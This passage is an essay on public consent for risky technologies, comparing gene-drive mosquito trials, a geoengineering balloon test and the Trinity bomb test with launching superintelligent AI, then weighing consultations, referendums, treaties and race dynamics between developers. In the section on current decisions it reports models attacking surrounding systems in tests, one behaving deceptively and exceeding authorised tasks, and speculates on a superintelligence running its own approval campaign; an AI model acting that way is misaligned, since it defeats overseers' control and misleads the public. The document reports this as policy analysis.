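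Target Malaria, a non-profit consortium funded mainly by the Gates Foundation and Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), planned to work up to a gene drive in stages, starting with altered mosquitoes that could not spread their genes for long. But even a release of harmless mosquitoes affects a whole village, and *Providing a policy framework for responsible gene drive research* points out that residents can't opt out as they could from a vaccine trial.

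The consortium therefore looked for a substitute for individual consent. *Proceedings of an expert workshop on community agreement for gene drive research* (Thizy, Pare Toe and colleagues, 2021) describes how participants settled on "community agreement", meaning permission to carry out the research on negotiated terms, with informed approval from all the relevant stakeholders. People who lived at a release site would take part most directly, and local authorities might speak for villages in the surrounding monitoring area. The general public would receive information, but researchers might not need its agreement. Participants recognised that a true gene drive would strain this scheme because it is designed to spread. A more successful drive would reach more people with a claim to be asked.

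Bana, a village of about 130 family compounds in Burkina Faso, was the first release site. *Small-scale release of non-gene drive mosquitoes in Burkina Faso* (Pare Toe, Barry and colleagues, 2021) reports that the team held 35 long interviews and 15 group discussions there. The team spent considerable time working out how the village would decide and how to record the decision, because villagers valued a person's spoken word but the researchers needed evidence. An audit then checked 49 criteria, including whether villagers could explain the release in their own words and knew that it would not protect them from malaria. In July 2019 the team released about 6,400 sterile male mosquitoes.

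The project had been working in Burkina Faso for seven years by then. Asking for the village's consent took only part of that time, because the team was also studying wild mosquitoes, building a secure laboratory and applying for permits. The discussions could run alongside the technical work, just as a vote could be held during a pause that safety requires anyway.

But the audit was internal, so the project was judging its own success. The journalist Zahra Moloo visited the area independently before the release. In *Cutting Corners on Consent*, she reports that people on the outskirts of the villages knew little about the plan and had no source of information except Target Malaria. *Assessing CRISPR/Cas9 potential in SDG3 attainment* quotes a representative of Bana who complained of hearing only about the advantages, but it also notes that surveys of villagers' knowledge in 2014 and 2019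 partly contradict such complaints. The villagers may have understood the release fairly well and still have heard a one-sided case for it.

Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who helped invent CRISPR gene drives, wants scientists to involve communities much earlier. *Driving towards ecotechnologies* (Najjar, Normandin et al., 2018), which he co-wrote, argues that open development guided by communities is both the most ethical approach and the one most likely to succeed, since public distrust could end a project. The commenter in the 2010 thread also gave a moral reason and a practical one, but did not keep both. Esvelt followed this approach in 2016 on the American islands of Nantucket and Martha's Vineyard. He asked residents about releasing mice resistant to Lyme disease before he had made any, and promised to stop if they refused.

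An island can decide for itself whether to release a gene drive more easily than a country in the middle of Africa, where the drive could spread to neighbouring countries. *Daisy-chain gene drives for the alteration of local populations* warns that a lack of international agreement could delay releases against malaria by years or even decades. It proposes a drive made of several linked parts, each of which helps the next to spread. Nothing helps the first part to spread, so it gradually disappears, and then the others disappear in turn. A community could use this drive with little effect on its neighbours, though it would probably have to keep releasing mosquitoes to protect a large area.

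In July 2025 Burkina Faso's biosafety and environmental agencies approved a second release, this time of male mosquitoes whose offspring are mostly male. Target Malaria also reports that the villages at its field sites have agreed to its work. On 11 August it released about 16,000 of these mosquitoes, which carried no gene drive, in the village of Souroukoudingan (Kupferschmidt, 2025, *After ‘humiliating’ raid, Burkina Faso halts ‘gene drive’ project to fight malaria*). A week later the authorities ordered the team to stop. On 22 August the research ministry, which supervises the biosafety agency that had issued one of the permits, ended the whole project. Officials sealed the laboratories and ordered the remaining mosquitoes destroyed, and the released ones were treated with insecticide.

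Kupferschmidt reports that, after a disinformation campaign against the project, the government cited a lack of public support. UA.News' *African countries seek to decide the fate of gene drive themselves* lists its other reasons as biosafety, limited impact and scientific sovereignty. The military government, which took power in a coup, is a poor judge of public support and did not hold a vote. But Target Malaria couldn't show national support either, because it had concentrated on the villages and the regulators.

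Ending the project probably caused no deaths in 2025, since the released mosquitoes were never meant to reduce malaria. It could lead to deaths later if it delays a working gene drive. If a drive could prevent half of the world's malaria deaths, about 300,000 more people would die for each year of delay, most of them children. The consortium hopes to begin field trials somewhere in Africa by 2030, and Uganda has allowed it to import the male-biased mosquitoes for laboratory work. Nobody has yet released a gene-drive mosquito.

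Other methods reduce the number of deaths that a gene drive could prevent. According to AllAfrica's *Burkina Faso Records Dramatic Drop in Malaria Burden* (2026), the country's reported malaria deaths fell from about 3,500 in 2024 to just under 2,000 in 2025, after it distributed nets, sprayed homes and expanded vaccination. These counts miss many deaths; Target Malaria (2025) cites a WHO estimate of more than 16,000 for 2023. The fall still suggests that existing methods can save many people while a gene drive is delayed, if governments pay for them.

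### A balloon test in Sweden

Häggström considers geoengineering perhaps the closest analogy to deploying superhuman AI, because both could affect almost everyone on Earth. Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight back into space, for example with particles in the stratosphere. In 2017 the Harvard researchers Frank Keutsch and David Keith announced plans for a small outdoor test, the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx). At a height of 20 kilometres, a balloon would release up to about two kilograms of material such as chalk dust, far too little to affect the climate, then fly back through the plume to measure it.

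Harvard appointed an advisory committee in 2019 to review the experiment and work out how to involve the public. The researchers planned a first flight near Kiruna in northern Sweden for June 2021, to test the balloon and its instruments without releasing particles. In February 2021 the Saami Council, which represents the indigenous people of the region, joined Swedish environmental groups in demanding that the flight be cancelled. They objected that nobody had consulted them and that the technology was too dangerous to develop. The Swedish Space Corporation withdrew, and the advisory committee recommended postponing the flight until the team had held discussions in Sweden. The balloon never flew, and Harvard announced the end of the experiment in March 2024.

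The flight itself posed almost no danger, but the objectors were right that it was a step towards something much larger. People who object to a technology as a whole have good reason to object early, before money and careers depend on it. But early refusals also prevent research that might show whether the technology is safe. An AI company that offers to test a system before launch could meet the same objection.

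Stopping such research could mean losing a way to save many lives, but how many is uncertain. In a 2024 study, Keith and colleagues estimated that cooling the planet by 1°C in 2080 could prevent about 400,000 temperature-related deaths a year, though their range of uncertainty included no benefit. In their estimate, deaths fell in hotter, poorer regions and rose in cooler, richer ones, so the people with the most to gain mostly lived far from Sweden. The Saami had a good claim to be asked about a flight over their land, but not to decide for India whether anyone should ever develop the technology. The advisory committee also had no way to ask Indians.

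### The Trinity test

On 16 July 1945 the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, tested its first bomb in the New Mexico desert. Three years before the test, code-named Trinity, the physicist Edward Teller had wondered whether such a blast could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If each fusion released enough energy to start others, the reaction might spread round the world. Teller's colleague Hans Bethe soon found this extremely unlikely, and the work continued.

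Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller later set out the calculation in a report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*. They compared the energy fusing nitrogen would release with the energy the hot air would lose as radiation. If the losses are larger, the reaction dies out. They found that the losses were always larger, even on assumptions that greatly favoured ignition. The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, roughly a thousand times hotter than an exploding fission bomb, where the losses were about 1.6 times the energy released.

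Häggström quotes the report's last sentence, which calls further work on the subject "highly desirable", and objects that the test went ahead despite this doubt. But the report is dated August 1946, more than a year after Trinity, so that sentence couldn't have warned anyone before the test. Still, it shows that the physicists did not consider the question completely closed even then. Häggström sees a parallel with GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 after reporting that it was "probably not yet capable of" copying itself and gathering resources, and that further research was needed. The physicists were in a better position, though, because they could use known physical laws to limit the worst case, while OpenAI had to rely mainly on what the model had failed to do in tests.

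Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the writer Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped if the chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. Bethe denied that anyone had calculated such a probability. If Compton did apply that limit, it was more than 6,000 times stricter than the 2 percent risk that Scott Aaronson would accept from AI. With some 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a risk at that limit still meant about 7,000 expected deaths.

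The physicists were right about the atmosphere, but a later calculation about a nuclear weapon was wrong. In 1954 American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, that they expected to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT. It released the energy of fifteen million because they had overlooked how one form of lithium would react. Radioactive fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The company with the finished superintelligence might also overlook something important, even if it calculates the risk carefully, so outsiders should check its calculation.

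The project's leaders could not have asked the public about Trinity without revealing the bomb to their enemies. They also had reasons to hurry. Historians estimate that more than 100,000 people a month were dying in Asia by 1945, and President Truman wanted a result before he met Stalin at Potsdam. But a few trusted physicists from outside the project could have checked the ignition calculation in secret, perhaps within weeks, which would have delayed the test less than a public debate.

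People near the site faced more ordinary dangers without being asked. About half a million lived within 150 miles. The army did not warn them, and after the blast it told newspapers that an ammunition store had exploded. Fallout drifted over farms and ranches. Until 2025, the US Congress's compensation scheme for radiation victims did not cover New Mexicans exposed by the test.

### How an AI launch compares

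A failed launch, like an ignited atmosphere, would kill everyone. The dangers of the other technologies are easier to contain. A gene drive could be very hard to recall, but people would survive to study the damage. Particles in the stratosphere fall out within a year or two, although stopping a large programme suddenly would cause rapid warming. An edited human gene spreads only through a family's descendants, so China could punish He Jiankui after the first births and discourage others from copying him. Nobody could punish an AI company after a failed launch, so a rule against launching without permission would need enforcement before any launch.

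Target Malaria could also begin with mosquitoes that couldn't change the wild population for long, so the villagers of Bana could agree to a small step without accepting a gene drive. Weaker AI systems are a poorer guide to what comes next, because they can't reliably show how a system able to overpower its makers would behave.

Asking people stopped some projects, but those who were asked did not always refuse. In Burkina Faso, the villagers whom Target Malaria consulted agreed, and the opposition came from national critics and a ministry. In Sweden, it came from people whom the Harvard team had not approached. An AI company that consulted only its customers and its own government could expect similar opposition, because its launch would affect everyone else as well.

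Delay is a more serious objection to seeking consent for AI than it was for these field trials. The altered mosquitoes and the balloon would have saved nobody immediately, so there was time to ask the public before lives depended on the answer. Launching a powerful AI system might bring the danger and the cures at the same time, so the company would have to ask earlier, as Esvelt did with his mice.

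Competition also makes waiting harder for an AI company. Harvard and Target Malaria had no close rival about to run the same experiment, and no investors who would lose billions if it were delayed. The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear that Germany would build a bomb first. By the end of 1944, Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who had joined only because of that fear, left the project. Nearly all his colleagues stayed, and they tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

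## Procedures for asking, and what happens if rivals do not wait

In 2026, the companies with the most powerful AI systems choose their own release dates without needing outside approval, whereas the Manhattan Project answered to a government. How these companies choose is the best available evidence of how one of them would handle a superintelligence.

### Who decides now

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it was still testing. Under the company's safety rules, a model can earn that rating by finding unknown flaws in many well-protected computer systems and exploiting them without human help. OpenAI said it published the finding partly to be transparent with the public (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, described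 several weeks of delay and new safeguards, and concluded that Astra was safe enough to release. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of GPT-6 Astra. Selected organisations got the model first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

So the public had 27 days' notice and no vote. OpenAI wrote the standard and then decided that Astra met it. In its account, the company mentions outside testers but no public consultation. After its agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation in July, OpenAI built a trap to see whether a model would attack the surrounding systems instead of doing its task. An earlier model, with its normal safeguards switched off, tried to in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. This is useful evidence about one kind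 of misbehaviour, but it can't show whether people accept the remaining risk. TechRadar's *GPT-6 is here, but what if we just said 'no thanks'* quotes Sam Altman, who wrote around that time that "no one fully understands the consequences of this".

OpenAI also decided by itself not to release a model. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the company cancelled the model's October launch after internal tests showed that it behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and tended to go beyond its authorised tasks. The head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". It is reassuring that a company with eager rivals would give up a release. But OpenAI sets the bar itself and could lower it, and the public heard about the decision afterwards.

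The US government has mostly asked for cooperation. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order asking developers to give the government early access to their models. The time for this voluntary review had shrunk from 90 days in an earlier draft to 30, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). On 29 September Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI in general. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as a voluntary commitment by each company to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and put an independent board committee in charge of the arrangement.

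The outside auditor is the most useful part of the accord, but Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single method of testing, so a company could presumably choose a lenient auditor. Yeni Safak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the measures are meant to give companies, customers and the public more confidence in AI systems, but the public had no role beyond being reassured. Trump called the one-page document "almost like a constitution", according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*, but elected state conventions debated the US Constitution for months before it took effect.

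In November 2026 the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one," Amodei answered, adding that he was deeply uncomfortable with a few companies making these decisions. Townhall's *Should Voters Get a Say on AI?* (2026) defends the arrangement. It argues that fearful voters would stop nearly every advance, that the American founders distrusted direct democracy, and that customers already steer AI through the market. The founders' distrust is a reason to leave the decision to elected representatives, not to companies. Relying on the market leaves out everyone who buys nothing, as does the argument that chatbot users have already consented.

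Critics of the companies overstate their case too. The Business Times' *Big Tech should not get to decide unilaterally*, an opinion piece from the same month, claims that no other industry lets firms judge for themselves whether their products are safe to release. Makers of furniture and most software do judge this for themselves, but a system that might kill everyone clearly belongs with drugs and airliners, whose makers are not allowed to.

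### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known demand for public agreement is a 30-word sentence that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, lasting until scientists broadly agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the project also has "strong public buy-in". In a short preamble, they welcome other AI tools and list the dangers that worry them, from unemployment and lost liberties to extinction.

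Hardin names signatories who agree on little else, including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and Susan Rice, President Obama's national security adviser. Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck signed from the American right. Evangelical leaders, an adviser to the Pope, five Nobel laureates, the former Irish president Mary Robinson, and Prince Harry and Meghan also signed. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the blogger thezvi counted 32,214 names soon after the statement was published. The range of signatories is impressive, but they are only about one in 250,000 people worldwide, and they all chose to sign.

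Russell described the statement as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures. That description fits the statement's first condition but not its second, which would keep the prohibition in force until the public approved, even if every expert accepted a proof of safety.

The signatories don't say whose buy-in they mean, how strong it must be or who would measure it. Buy-in is also a poor substitute for consent, since a good sales campaign can produce it. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who signed, remembers colleagues saying that they needed to "sell the public on AGI" or people would not let them build it. The institute itself treated a poll of 2,000 Americans as if it had asked all of humanity. Its director, Anthony Aguirre, complained that no developer had asked humanity whether this was OK, and added, "We did", referring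 to the poll.

Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in Trump's White House, complained that any workable version of the demand "would not feel nice to sign". According to thezvi, Ball thought that stopping everyone from building superintelligence would take a global organisation with almost unchecked power. The writer Scott Alexander replied that people can first show that many of them care about an issue and then work out a plan. Tegmark said campaigners were right to demand an end to child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour".

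This is a fair defence of a petition. But the legislators who banned child labour eventually had to set an age, and a prohibition meant to end needs clear terms even more, because someone has to recognise when it ends. Ball said he would have kept quiet about a statement that nobody should ever build superintelligence. The "until" troubled him because he couldn't see how research would continue under it.

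One of the blog's readers asked whether any technology, from fire to mobile phones, had ever had public buy-in. Some have, including the polio vaccine. American parents volunteered more than a million children for its 1954 trial. Most of the reader's examples also needed less agreement, because people who disliked a technology such as television could choose not to buy it.

### From consultation to treaty

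The procedures that might supply this agreement differ greatly in how much they bind the company. The weakest are consultations that developers run themselves. OpenAI's leaders wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds and defaults of AI systems, and admitted that they did not know how to arrange this. That same week, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with such democratic processes. It later set up a team to continue the work. In 2025 it surveyed more than 1,000 people in various countries about how its models should behave and changed some of its rules.

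In 2023, Anthropic tried something similar, called Collective Constitutional AI. With the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project, it invited about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, then trained an experimental model on the result. Anthropic later added one of the principles, about respecting disability rights, to the rules for its main model, Claude.

Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* dismisses this as "market research", since the company decides whether to use what it hears. That is a little harsh, because both companies did change some rules. But neither asked whether it should build a more powerful system or when it should launch one. Amodei's essay of September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, leaves out the same questions. He writes that society must have a say in how the technology "is used", which assumes that somebody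 has already built it.

The political theorist Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, wants a *citizens' assembly* that represents all of humanity and is independent of both the companies and national governments. Its members would be ordinary people, chosen by lot, who hear from experts, discuss the question and vote. In 2021 a Global Assembly of 100 people, chosen by lot from around the world, spent 68 hours online discussing climate change, so the idea is workable. But a random sample of 100 can easily miss the public's true view by ten percentage points, so a close vote would be weak evidence of what most people think.

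An assembly's greater weakness is that governments can ignore it. No state had to follow the Global Assembly. In France, President Macron promised to pass on the proposals from a climate convention of 150 citizens "without filter", then weakened or dropped many of them. An assembly on AI would have real power only if a government or company had bound itself beforehand to accept the verdict.

Legislation binds companies whether they agree or not, and voters can remove the legislators. The most ambitious American proposal is the Sanders and Casar bill. Landes explains in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that it would halt work on systems trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations until a federal review process was running. Breaking the law could mean up to 20 years in prison. Landes distinguishes this temporary pause from the permanent ban on superintelligence,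 which the public could lift only through a new act of Congress.

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, which makes some law more likely. But both versions of the bill were still in committee and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, and the president could veto a new one. The computing limit would also soon be outdated. If training methods became twice as efficient every year, after three years a developer could build an equally capable system with an eighth of the computing and stay under the limit. And Congress answers only to Americans, so its approval would not give the farmer in Malawi a say.

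A *referendum* gives the decision to voters. In 1978 Austria held one on whether to switch on a finished nuclear power station at Zwentendorf. Voters refused by a margin of about 30,000, and the station never opened. Voters can also choose a delay. In 1990 the Swiss approved a ten-year halt to new nuclear plants and on the same day rejected a permanent phase-out. According to Landes, American towns and counties voted on about 45 measures concerning data centres in November 2026, and about 33 restrictive ones passed. These votes gave people a direct say over the data centres but not over the AI systems inside them, and most of those voters were worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

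No authority exists to run a world referendum, and many governments, including China's, don't hold free national votes. A newer problem is that campaigners already use AI to draft ballot initiatives, collect signatures and persuade voters, as the political scientist David Altman describes in *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (2026). A company with a finished superintelligence could have it write the campaign for its own launch. A fair vote would have to forbid this, but officials might be unable to tell whether the company had obeyed.

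A *treaty* is the only procedure that could bind rivals in different countries. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. The body would inspect the most powerful AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment, and it could look for secret projects by tracking computing power and electricity use. Amodei has suggested joint oversight by elected governments, which he thinks would be "the work of years". Under a treaty, governments would give the consent, and some of them are unelected. Countries outside the treaty would also remain free to launch powerful systems.

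### Asking without adding to the wait

If the directors began any of these procedures on the day they finished the system, the procedure might run for years while people died. Comparable exercises have varied widely in length.

| Exercise | Time taken |
|---|---|
| India's general election of 2024, with about 640 million voters | 6 weeks of voting |
| Global Assembly on climate change, 2021 | 11 weeks of meetings |
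| OpenAI's democratic-input grants, from offer to results | 8 months |
| Ireland's citizens' assembly on abortion and the referendum that followed | 18 months |
| European Union's AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3 years and 4 months |
| International Atomic Energy Agency, from proposal to founding | 3 years and 7 months |

Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, wrote in November 2026 that superintelligence was arriving and that the next year would matter greatly. He may be wrong, and people who sell AI have reasons to exaggerate how fast it is advancing. If he is right, a treaty or an Irish-style process started now would probably finish too late.

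Voting is quick, even with hundreds of millions of voters. Most of the time goes on deciding who votes, what the options are and who counts the votes, and people can settle these questions before the system exists. Suppose a company expects to finish its system in three years. An assembly could draft the options in the first year and the public could vote in the second, leaving a year for delays. If the company waits until the third year to begin this process, it is responsible for most of the resulting delay.

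Voters asked so early would be judging a system that nobody had seen. They can deal with this by approving conditions for a launch instead of a date. They might allow a launch once evaluators whom the company neither chose nor paid estimated the probability of catastrophe at below 1 percent, the company had made a binding promise to supply the new medicines in poor countries, and an elected body could switch the system off. The 82-year-old man with heart failure might accept a higher risk than his granddaughter would, but they could both see the number they were arguing about.

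Somebody must be able to check whether the conditions have been met. If a rule required ten passed safety tests in a row, with tests like those in Bostrom's model, a system with a 10 percent risk would meet it about 35 percent of the time. Requiring 29 passes cuts that to just under 5 percent, but a much safer system, with a 1 percent risk, would then fail at least once about a quarter of the time. Stricter rules catch more of the dangerous systems but also delay more of the safe ones, so voters should know both figures before they choose.

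The remaining steps can take place during the safety pause after the system is finished. The evaluators could publish their results, and if they found something voters hadn't considered, a short second vote could confirm or withdraw permission. With the registers and ballot papers ready, that might take two months.

### If a rival launches first

All of this assumes that waiting is a realistic option for the company. Its directors may reply that if they wait, a less careful rival will launch instead, and the public will gain nothing from the delay.

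Take two developers, North and South. Each can launch now or spend a year on a vote and safety research. If both wait, the catastrophe probability falls from 20 to 10 percent. If either launches now, everyone faces 20 percent. Suppose the directors of each company value sole control of the first superintelligence at 100 points, shared control at 50 and their own survival at 100. If both wait, North's directors can expect 0.9 × (100 + 50) = 135 points. Their other results work the same way:

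| Points for North | South waits | South launches |
|---|---|---|
| North waits | 135 | 80 |
| North launches | 160 | 120 |

North does better by launching whether or not South does, and the same is true for South. So both launch and get 120 points each, although each would have got 135 if both had waited. Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. It can arise even if the directors mean no harm and don't think the launch is safe. Each company's early launch harms the other, and neither can prevent the other's launch by waiting.

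The result changes if the directors care more about staying alive. If they value their survival at 1,000 points, the table becomes:

| Points for North | South waits | South launches |
|---|---|---|
| North waits | 945 | 800 |
| North launches | 880 | 840 |

Now North prefers to wait if it is at least about 38 percent sure that South will wait too. This change happens when the directors value their lives at more than 350 points, three and a half times the value of sole control, as most people presumably do. In that case the companies mainly need a way to check on each other, such as inspectors in each other's data centres. Rai notes that Altman and Amodei both joined calls for a slower pace in September 2026. One would expect this if each were willing to wait provided the other did, though a company risks little by joining such calls.

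In the first table, where the directors care less about survival, a promise isn't enough. A penalty of more than 50 points for launching early would make waiting the better choice whatever the rival did. Legislators would have to apply it before the launch, for instance by cutting off the company's computing power.

The objection is more serious if one company really is more careful than the other. Suppose North's system has a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe now and would have a 5 percent chance after a year, while South would launch at 30 percent. If r is the chance that South launches during North's year of waiting, the total risk from waiting is

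5 + 25r percent,

which is below 10 percent only if r is less than one in five. Above that, North makes everyone safer by launching at once. This is a good argument in principle, but both companies can use it. South's directors probably think that they are the careful ones, and North's preparations to launch are their best evidence that they must hurry. North also has a financial interest in believing that South is close.

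Even a sound version of the argument excuses North only from a long delay. North could still ask people in advance what it should do if a more dangerous rival were about to launch, and many might tell it to go first. Voters could include that emergency in the conditions they approved, and the outside evaluators could judge whether it had arrived.

### How a pause can go wrong

Some methods of making rivals wait could also leave people worse off. Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, might backfire.

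If developers had to wait for public consent, work could move to less scrupulous developers, to uncooperative countries or underground. If the law made an exception for national security, work could move into military laboratories, with more emphasis on weapons and less outside scrutiny. Signatories of a treaty might cheat, or come into conflict over accusations of cheating. Campaigners for waiting might also convince governments that AI is strategically important, which could make them race harder.

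Pausing, or campaigning for a pause, carries other risks. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that would have helped. If nobody heeds the warnings about AI and no catastrophe follows, the people who gave them lose credibility. A badly drafted law might add paperwork without improving safety. A campaign might radicalise some of its supporters, or lead companies and officials to unite against safety researchers. A pause might cause a recession that makes countries more hostile to one another, and it would prolong the dangers, including those from existing AI, that a superintelligence could help to prevent.

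Bostrom also worries about what happens when a pause ends. Chips and algorithms may keep improving while nobody is allowed to train a larger system. If the computing power available to a developer tripled every year, then after a three-year pause it could train a system with 27 times as much computing power in a single jump, and society would have had no experience of the steps in between. The pause might also never end, and a control apparatus strong enough to enforce it everywhere might become tyrannical.

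These are plausible dangers, and Bostrom doesn't estimate how likely any of them is. Some also make others less likely, since a pause that many developers evade is unlikely to need a global police state. In 2023, OpenAI's leaders argued that stopping superintelligence would require something like global surveillance and might fail even then. thezvi rejects the idea that the only choices are to build superintelligence as soon as possible or to create an all-powerful world authority.

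Developers could also slow down without stopping completely. In the same 2023 essay, OpenAI's leaders suggested that developers could agree to cap the yearly growth in AI capability. That would avoid much of the sudden jump after a full stop. Amodei's 2026 essay calls for developers to create the ability to slow down deliberately, so that safety research can catch up. He proposes outside evaluators inside each company, then coordination across the industry, then cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and Altman promised to match it. These evaluators would make cheating harder and could tell the public how large the risk is, but they could not refuse a launch on the public's behalf.

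Bostrom most favors a pause in which the leading company uses up its lead on extra precautions. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends on its own when a competitor catches up. He estimates that current leads are a few months. That would be long enough to hold a vote that officials had already prepared, but not one they had to organize from scratch.

He expects a government moratorium to bring more of the dangers he lists, and to last too long if it grows out of a mass movement against AI instead of officials' judgement. This is a reason to fear involving the public at all, but Switzerland's experience is mixed. Its ten-year halt to nuclear plants lapsed on time in 2000, and voters rejected an extension three years later. A five-year ban on growing genetically modified crops, which voters approved in 2005, is still in force because parliament has repeatedly extended it.

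### An agreement between two countries

Bostrom also describes a short pause between the United States and China. If their projects were about equally advanced, neither could safely stop alone, but both could suspend large training runs for a fixed period while inspectors checked that their biggest data centres were idle. This would solve much of the problem that North and South face, and two governments can reach an agreement faster than two hundred can.

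Together the two countries have about 22 percent of the world's people. If they then agreed on a launch date, the other 78 percent would run the same risk of extinction without having been asked. Those people might also lose out if the launch succeeded. The two governments could keep most of the benefits, offer other countries some medicine and money in return for cooperation, and use force to stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. Even a perfectly aligned system could enforce this monopoly forever.

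People who fear this often cite the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which five countries keep their bombs and the rest promise not to build any. Joining that treaty was voluntary, and though nearly every country did, India, Pakistan and Israel never have. Countries outside a joint American and Chinese launch could not stay out of it in the same way. Ukraine is a more worrying precedent, because it agreed in 1994 to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory in return for security assurances, and Russia invaded it anyway.

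If only two governments agree, a pause is easier to defend than a launch. Patients elsewhere who had hoped for a cure would have grounds to object to the pause too, but it would expose nobody to a new danger. The two governments could therefore agree to a pause on their own and promise in the same document not to launch until other countries had approved the terms. They would be more likely to make that promise if other countries could withhold something they need. Some can for now, because the most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan and the machines that print them come from a single Dutch company.
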